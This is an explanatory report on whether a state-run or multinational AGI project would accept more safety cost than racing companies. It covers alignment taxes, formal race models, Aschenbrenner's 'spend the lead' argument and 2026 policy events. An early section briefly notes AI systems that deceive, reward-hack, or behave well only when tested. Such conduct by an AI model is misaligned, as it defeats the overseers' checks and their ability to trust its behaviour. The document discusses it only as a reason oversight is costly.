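# Would a government-run or multinational AGI project spend more on safety?

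## What is being proposed, and what counts as a safety cost?

In a government-run AGI project, a state would direct the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, instead of leaving it to competing companies. In a multinational project, several states would direct the work together. Advocates often model the project on either the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, or CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now build the most capable AI systems.

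People want public AGI projects for reasons such as beating a rival country, keeping a powerful technology under elected control, or making it safer. The safety argument is that companies competing for customers and investors would fall behind if they waited, whereas a public project could accept more delay and expense to make its system safe. Testing this argument requires being clear about what AGI is, what counts as a safety cost, and which kind of project would replace the companies.

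### Why AGI may be expensive to check

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how capable a system must be. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, uses a stricter definition that requires systems to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

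How capable a system must be to count as AGI affects the cost of oversight, which is the checking of an AI system's work and behaviour by people, other AI systems or outside reviewers. One well-educated adult can usually check another's work, but nobody can check an AI system's work in the same way if the system outperforms every expert.

Volume is a problem even below that level. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 engineering designs a day and a competent review of each takes one person a working day. Reviewing everything takes 1,000 reviewers. With only 50 reviewers, 95 percent of the designs go into use unreviewed. Once the work exceeds the reviewers' competence, hiring more of them stops helping, and the developer needs other AI systems to assist with checking. Those systems cost money to build and run, and somebody has to establish that they are trustworthy too.

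A system may also behave well only when it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites deception and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended job, as evidence of how hard the problem is. She adds that some dangers could appear during training, before release, so testing has to start early and be repeated. Companies have chosen different intervals. OpenAI's framework called for new tests at each doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of testing under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

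### Four ways of paying

AI researchers often call the extra cost of a safer system an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Despite the name, it includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains. In the early days of ChatGPT, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into development effort, lost performance and time to deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Counting computing power separately helps when comparing owners, because a government might spend generously on safety but still be unwilling to give up scarce chips or time.

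A hypothetical company has a yearly budget of $10 billion, 2,000 technical staff and a five-month lead over its nearest rival. Its new model is ready on 1 January and would earn $400 million a month.

The company can put money and staff into safety, for example by moving 200 people to safety work and spending $100 million on outside reviewers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would have been a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

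It can pay in computing power. If the model must answer every request twice so that a checking system can pick the better answer, each request takes twice the computation, a cost of 100 percent. Four attempts on a tenth of requests add 30 percent. (Leike's post puts this case at 40 percent, which counts the original attempt as an extra one.)

Delay is the third kind of safety cost. If the company holds the model until 1 April, it forgoes $1.2 billion in revenue, and its lead may fall from five months to two. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an instruction-following product and later cut the process to about three months by reusing tools and data. Leike warned that such time savings would end because more capable models would eventually need new alignment methods.

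Finally, the company can give up capability or leave it undeployed. It might remove the model's ability to work unattended and lose a quarter of its sales, or $100 million a month. It might also sell only to a few vetted customers. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in the first half of 2026, offering it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Such restrictions may lose users to competitors. OpenAI had earlier launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the two rivals, though Leike cautions that the products also differed in other ways.

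Some safety work costs a developer nothing on balance. People who compared answers preferred, on average, those from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Any owner would pay for training like InstructGPT's that makes a product so much more useful, so such spending is weak evidence of whether an owner would sacrifice something for safety.

### From regulated companies to a worldwide project

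Private development under regulation is the arrangement closest to present practice. Companies own the systems and decide what to build, and the state sets conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how these rules could tighten in steps. Companies would submit risk assessments before large training runs, meet stricter security standards and open their data centres to auditors. Regulators could eventually refuse permission to train or release a model. The American version in 2026 is looser. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the federal review of the company's Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

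Companies can also work as defence contractors. They stay private, but their staff hold security clearances, and the state becomes a customer they depend on and gets priority in a crisis. The Cairo Review considers this a more likely American outcome than outright state ownership. OpenAI moved in this direction in February 2026 with a contract to put its models on classified military networks. Anthropic had just refused similar terms because they did not explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In that dispute, the government wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did on how the military might use AI, but the limits did not concern how much testing a developer should do.

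In a national project, one government directs AGI development, whether the staff are civil servants or contractors' employees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes: nationalizing existing developers, starting a new government project, or forming a partnership with companies. The government would probably also have to absorb friendly projects and block others. None of these routes guarantees caution. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the status quo, and recommends a board with legal power to refuse new training runs and a procedure for emergency pauses, though a government could reject either one.

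Several allied states could run a project together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, take in the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. Other proposals borrow from CERN or from Intelsat, the international satellite organization. A single worldwide project would include China as well as the United States, so that no major power built AGI outside it. It would do more than an international inspectorate such as the International AI Agency that Belfield also proposes, which would monitor national regulation and promote research and access while companies or states did the large-scale development.

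### Public ownership without centralization

Public ownership of AI companies doesn't require centralization, which means replacing several competing developers with one. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half the stock of the major AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund for the American people. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026) reports that President Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of government stakes, while his former AI adviser David Sacks has warned against them. Under either form of ownership, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep racing one another, and the government, as a shareholder, would gain from their sales.

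A government could also centralize AGI development without taking ownership of companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government might use the act to claim so much computing power for one project that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this in practice.

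The distinction matters to the safety argument because transferring shares to public ownership might weaken the pressure for profit but leaves rivals in place. Merging the developers removes domestic rivals, whoever owns the merged developer.

### Who has proposed a public project

The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published in November with the votes of all twelve commissioners, put first among its key recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of suppliers' queues. The recommendation contains no safety measure. It also doesn't require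 the companies to be nationalized or merged, so it could produce several well-funded contractors working faster.

Altman's support for the idea is more tentative. While defending the Pentagon contract in a public Q&A on X, Altman wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", then added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports the remark alongside Altman's fear of a world in which AI companies act as though they had more power than the government. That concern is about democratic authority, which a legislature might use to slow AGI down or to speed it up.

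In October 2026, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman made a much more forceful case. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few untrustworthy owners should not control. It attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that, on Ackerman's reading, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also cites an Anthropic researcher who kept working on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, which Ackerman sees as "capitalist nihilism". A follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), argued that the owners should get no compensation, that the government could use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies, and that the issue was one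 of sovereignty.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come closer to an argument about safety costs in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to be more careful than other companies, but market incentives then turned both into guardians of investor value. If they are right, replacing the executives with more conscientious ones would not be enough.

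As of December 2026, no government has announced a project to build AGI under its own direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast one by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In June 2026 The Cairo Review found that neither Washington nor Beijing had nationalized its leading AI companies. China steers its companies through procurement, licensing and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that the Genesis Mission, an American programme that officials liken to the Manhattan Project, applies AI to 278 science projects rather than trying to train a bigger chatbot. Evidence about how a public AGI project would behave therefore has to come from theory, other technologies and how governments treat private AI companies.

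### The question, stated precisely

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between reducing what developers must give up to make AI safe and getting them to accept that sacrifice, as the EA Forum summarizes in its entry on the alignment tax. The argument for a public project concerns the second. For any measure that would make an AGI system safer, a developer would accept only so much expense, additional computing, delay or lost capability. The question is whether a government, or a group of governments, would accept more than a company would, and how much more.

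A project can spend more money on safety than another while spending a smaller share of its budget. A company that puts $300 million of a $10 billion budget into safety spends 3 percent. A national project that puts in $1 billion of a $50 billion budget spends over three times as much money, but 2 percent of its budget. The larger sum buys more research of the kind a developer pays for once, but the share is the better measure for checking that grows with the amount of AI in use.

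A fair test also has to separate the effect of the owner from the effect of having fewer competitors. Comparing five racing companies with one national project doesn't do this, because they differ in both respects. Leike observed that even a company without competitors has reasons to skimp on safety, since a weaker model is worth less to customers, high costs put off investors, and every day of delay postpones income.

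The size of any increase matters as much as its direction. Suppose competing companies would wait at most three months for safety work and a public project would wait a year. Switching to a public project would then make a difference only if the work takes between three months and a year, because the companies would do shorter work anyway and the public project would not wait for longer work. Developers do not know how long the work will take. Anthropic has said that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

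## Why might a public project accept more delay and expense than competing companies?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known version of the safety argument for a public project. Formal models of technological races help show when the argument holds.

### Spending the lead

Some AI companies have promised to do whatever safety requires when the time comes, but Aschenbrenner doubts that anyone should "stake the lives of every American" on that promise, because the companies are startups under ordinary commercial pressure. He expects this pressure to matter most during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in about a year. At least one company would probably neglect safety then, and competition could push the others to keep up.

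His remedy is to "spend some of our lead", which means giving up part of the American lead over China to make time for safety work. Suppose three American companies are a month apart, and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind the leader. The leader can pause for one month before a domestic rival catches up. If the three merge, the combined project can pause for eight months before the Chinese developer catches up, even though the country's lead is the same.

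The companies could also pause together under a regulator's orders. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly enough for officials to spend years on evaluations and standards. He expects something closer to a war, with the situation changing every week. In his example, a developer's alignment measurements have become ambiguous, and its leaders wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. They then receive intelligence that China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to decide whether to delay.

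Theft of the model's weights can erase a project's lead before the project can use it for safety work. A rival with a copy of the weights is no longer eight months behind, and the world then depends on the rival's precautions too. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough reason for a government project, because he doubts that a private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage.

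Aschenbrenner would almost never recommend heavy state involvement in industry, and he expects the US government to act late and clumsily, as it did at first with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. An American committee later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner writes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to handle the safety decisions, but he thinks that leaving them to startups would be worse.

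In the essay, Aschenbrenner forecast a government project for 2027 or 2028. It would probably operate through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, with the leading companies agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge.

The argument gives good reason to think that a merged project could wait longer than a company, but weaker reason to think that it would. A project with an eight-month lead might spend six months of it on safety, or none. Aschenbrenner never says what the leaders in his example should decide about the three-month delay, and he also wants the project to build AGI fast and win the race against authoritarian powers.

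### A model of the race

How much of its lead a developer will give up for safety depends partly on how badly it wants to avoid coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

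A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins safely if e = 0, and it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by cutting precautions. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, since this is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

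(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety, s, that it can have without losing. This is s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead, Δ, is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a national project. Suppose the leading company is ahead by 0.1 and enmity between companies is 0.4. The leader then chooses a safety level of s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.15. That would be no better for the follower than staying behind, which is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

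Now the government merges the companies, and the nearest rival is a foreign state that is further behind, so the lead grows to 0.3. If enmity stayed at 0.4, safety would rise to 0.75. But a government may fear a hostile state's victory much more than one company fears another's. With enmity at 0.9, safety reaches only 0.33. If the merger prompts the rival state to speed up and cut the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.22, slightly below the companies' starting level.

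| Race | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| National project, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| National project, hostile rival state | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The same project after the rival speeds up | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 78% |

In this model, a merger makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. In the example, enmity grows by a factor of 2.25, so the national project needs a lead of more than 0.225 to be safer than the companies were.

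Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. If the n teams know one another's capabilities and μ is smaller than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the chance is 87.5 percent for five teams and 75 percent for two. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

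Developers can also reduce enmity without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the companies in the example pledge half the prize, and each values the donations no more than it would value a rival's victory. Effective enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.25 because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, and safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4, which is more than the national project achieved against the hostile state.

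The model is less informative about a developer with no rivals. Such a developer would choose s = 1, but only because the model's sole drawback to safety is the risk of losing the race. As Jan Leike pointed out, a company without competitors still loses income on every day of delay. Estimating how long a single developer would wait requires a model that counts delay itself as a loss.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

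*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns a value to time and distinguishes two reasons why competing companies hurry. It models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, a stricter standard than AGI. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving capability and researching safety.

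The danger at each moment is the hazard, λ, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is the speed at which it grows. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. The term k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, so it disappears when training stops. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.)

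Suppose the models in use add 2 percent a month to the hazard and training adds another 4 percent. If the company stops training for a year, the 4 percent disappears at once. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, a year of safety research reduces the rest to about 36 percent of its former level. When training resumes at the same speed, the total hazard is 2.1 percent a month instead of 6. But during the pause, the models already in use have about a 14 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a later catastrophe would otherwise be more than about 21 percent.

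Competing companies are reluctant to accept such pauses for two reasons. First, a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of becoming the market leader. Second, part of the risk created by one developer's speed falls on others (the hazard externality). A catastrophe would destroy what all three companies have at stake, but each company considers only its own loss.

Gan compares the two by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. For a company in a race, the required reduction is

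Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule that binds all three companies to the same pace, the required reduction falls to 0.25 percent, because nobody can gain a head start and everyone's losses count in setting the rule.

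| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

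The common rule almost stops capability research at first, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By then it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, and even 0.06 percent of it is more than each company had at the start.

Removing the contest between companies closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it happens first, but only 39 percent if the companies have already started counting the full risk they create. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because commercial rivalry and the companies' failure to count the full risk multiply each other's effects.

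Gan calculates the 69 months and the 5.8 percent from assumptions, which include the 18 months and the 75 percent. Those two assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as do the number of companies and a judgment that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause achieves this reduction, and the strength of the contest so that the racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The division of computing power, its growth and the size of the prize are also assumptions.

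The results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap, so the hazard externality matters more. If safety research produced no knowledge during a delay, waiting would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, so the companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The case for a patient owner therefore depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time.

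The model also separates the effects of delay and spending. If every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but the race continues, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the companies race harder and offset part of the benefit. The same spending under a common rule reduces the risk to 4.1 percent. A government that funded five times as much safety research but insisted on the same pace would be using the weaker remedy. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

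### What one developer would do

When Gan's formula is applied to a single developer (N = 1), the contest and the hazard externality disappear, leaving only the discount rate. A national project with no rivals would therefore take 69 months and run a 5.8 percent risk, the same as three companies under a common rule. This is the best numerical support for the argument that a public project would accept more delay.

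The risk also depends heavily on how patient the project's leaders are. Gan's companies discount the future by 3 percent a year. If the leaders of a national project discounted it by 9 percent a year, the formula would give a risk of about 12 percent. At 33 percent a year, which might describe an official who wants results before leaving office, the risk would be about 33 percent. If the leaders refused to accept more than a year's delay, the lowest risk they could achieve would be 47 percent. All of these are lower than 75 percent, but the differences among them come entirely from the leaders' patience, not the number of competitors.

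Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model. The closest substitute for a race between two national projects is the case of two racing companies, which gives 27.7 months and a 53 percent risk. This assumes the two governments want the prize no more than companies do. If a head start were twice as decisive between states, because military power depended on it, each project would require a 9.5 percent reduction in hazard before accepting another month of delay, compared with 8.3 percent for the three companies. Two governments would then race harder than three companies, as the enmity example also suggested.

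A government might still be more cautious than a company because it has more to lose. In a catastrophe, a company's owners can lose no more than their stake financially, whereas a government is responsible for its citizens' lives. Gan does not count losses outside the companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and notes that they would slow down more readily if they took society's losses into account. This reason for caution does not depend on the number of competitors, so it supports public ownership more directly than Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead does.

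But citizens also lose something from delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A government that counted every death from a catastrophe would also have to count the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. How long it waited would depend on how likely it thought the catastrophe was.

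### A careful project alongside the companies

A public project could enter the race alongside the companies, rather than replace them, and go more slowly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry moves some of it from safety to speed, and the danger rises.

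Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so each firm might as well stay in the race and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore sincerely fear AGI and call for regulation while still investing billions of dollars in it.

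More resources for each firm can make AGI safer when there are few firms, since each can pursue both speed and precautions, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. This gives some support to a well-funded project with few competitors and counts against subsidizing a race among many firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry", in which a government project puts safety before speed, can improve welfare in some environments. Such a project provides a safer route to AGI and can also make private competitors more careful. A company that credibly commits to going slowly has a similar effect in the model, because its rivals feel less pressure to hurry.

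Going by Gan's numbers, one careful developer can achieve only part of what a common rule would. When one of the three companies slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement under the common rule. A public project that replaced one company and left the other two racing would do about as well.

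In both models, the benefit comes from the entrant's caution, and a project isn't cautious just because it is public. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show what a government project that put safety first could accomplish, but a government that entered to beat its rivals would add another competitor to the race.

### Whether companies could slow down without a government

The case for a public project weakens if companies can restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh examine whether two firms that care only about profit could do so. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to a maximum, while a safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, in which case both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits forever.

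The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go above the threshold. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot both keep to a safe pace, because either would do better by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both firms no longer makes sense. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can last.

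With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 race. At 0.7 they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other, and at 1.2 constant racing cannot last. If faster safety research raises g to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms facing a hazard of 0.7 no longer race constantly. Faster safety research makes companies more willing to wait because waiting means giving up less growth.

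The middle range comes closest to the situation that advocates of a public project describe. Both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. Even this difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going. A merger would solve the problem, as would a credible threat by each firm to resume racing if the other did.

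The threat of punishment works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies often have more capable models in the lab than on the market, and a firm could use this delay to build up a lead before its rival noticed. At moderate levels of risk, firms therefore keep holding back only if new models become public soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the race was safest when no team knew anyone's capability. In their model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot punish a rival that cheats, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Companies that build one generation of models after another are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can punish cheating.

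On this account, a public project would add the most caution when the risk is moderate, because companies may then be stuck in a race they would all prefer to leave. If the danger is extreme and obvious to everyone, companies may slow down anyway out of self-interest. Companies that underestimate the danger will race, but a government that makes the same mistake might race too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

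### When customers reward safety

The argument for a public project depends on the assumption that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company can reply that customers don't want products that leak their data, destroy their files or embarrass them in public. Anthropic's founders built a strategy on this idea. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and AI companies come to compete on safety.

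*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a long race in which two developers share a market in every round. A developer that follows safety precautions pays for them and moves more slowly, while one that skips them moves faster, but customers may find out and refuse to buy its product in that round.

In a simple example, two developers compete for a market worth 4 in each round. The safe one spends 1 on precautions, and the unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. If customers never find out which developer is unsafe, it earns 2.4 a round and the safe one earns 0.6. If they find out half the time, the unsafe developer averages 1.2 and the safe one 1.8. The two earn the same when the chance of discovery is 37.5 percent. Above that, the safe developer earns more from sales, which gives companies a financial reason to take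 precautions even without regulation.

When the final prize is close, customers have almost no influence over an unsafe developer, because if it is caught it loses its current sales but not its chance of the prize. In a model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, the winner of the whole race gets a prize of 10,000. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round, and ordinary sales matter far more. If it lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, or 25 times the entire market. In the short race, if skipping precautions carries a disaster risk between about 33 and 78 percent, the developers as a group would do better to be safe, but competition leads them to be unsafe. Above 78 percent, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful.

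In that exercise, every developer competes equally with every other. When Cimpeanu and colleagues gave a few developers many more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became less common in both short and long races. A few influential companies could then set an example for the others, which would reduce the need for regulation.

Competition may reward safety that customers can see, such as reliable behaviour in daily use, but discourage a long delay over a danger that has not yet appeared. Visible safety is also the cheapest kind for an owner to provide, because it sells products. Advocates want a public project so that a long delay is possible, and if AGI is near, this is the kind of safety customers are least able to pay for.

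The companies' leaders have moved towards this view. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and that developers must slow the improvement of their models as well as invest in safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race does harm but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. Anthropic's success is some evidence that a company known for caution can prosper. It also gives the company a strong interest in how any slowdown works, and Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself.

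Sam Altman has likewise spoken of a need to pace development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he had discussed it with White House officials and considered it "in everyone's interest". Companies give up little by making such statements, and a chief executive who is losing a race has self-interested reasons to want a slower one. The employees' statement is harder to explain that way, because its signers come from rival companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that society may need the option to buy time. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps each company, and each country, from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support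 an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone down, but did not ask the government to build AGI itself.

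## Would rivalry between states bring the pressure back?

A government that merged its AI companies would end the commercial race between them, but it would probably do so to win the race with China, as both the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and Aschenbrenner want. The project's leaders would have no shareholders pressing them for revenue. They could still find it hard to wait, because a foreign government might use each month of delay to catch up.

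### How a merger would change the lead

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether centralizing Western AGI development would intensify or ease the race with China. They think this depends mainly on the size of the American lead, since a country that is far ahead has room to slow down. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing later. They think the extra time from a larger lead would be most valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

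A merger could speed up American development by pooling the companies' computing power. If the leading American company were on track to reach AGI in 24 months and the best Chinese developer in 32, the American lead would be eight months. If a merged project using the companies' combined chips could reach AGI in 18 months, the lead would grow to 14.

Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might innovate less without competitors. If these problems delayed the project by three months, its lead would be 11 months. The Chinese government might then centralize too, perhaps more efficiently. If that brought Chinese AGI forward from month 32 to month 25, the American lead would be four months, half of what it was before either country merged its developers. China might also try to slow the Americans down,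 for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Even a successful merger has a drawback, because it makes AGI arrive sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected date forward. In the example, pooling moves American AGI from month 24 to month 21, so legislators and outside safety researchers have three fewer months to prepare. The project gains time to study the dangerous systems themselves but loses time to study weaker ones. This may be a good trade, but only if the project's leaders slow down when they reach AGI.

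Politics could stop a national project from pausing, even with a longer lead. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a pause harder to defend than a company would. A company that pauses disappoints its investors, but critics could accuse a government of throwing away an advantage that taxpayers had paid for.

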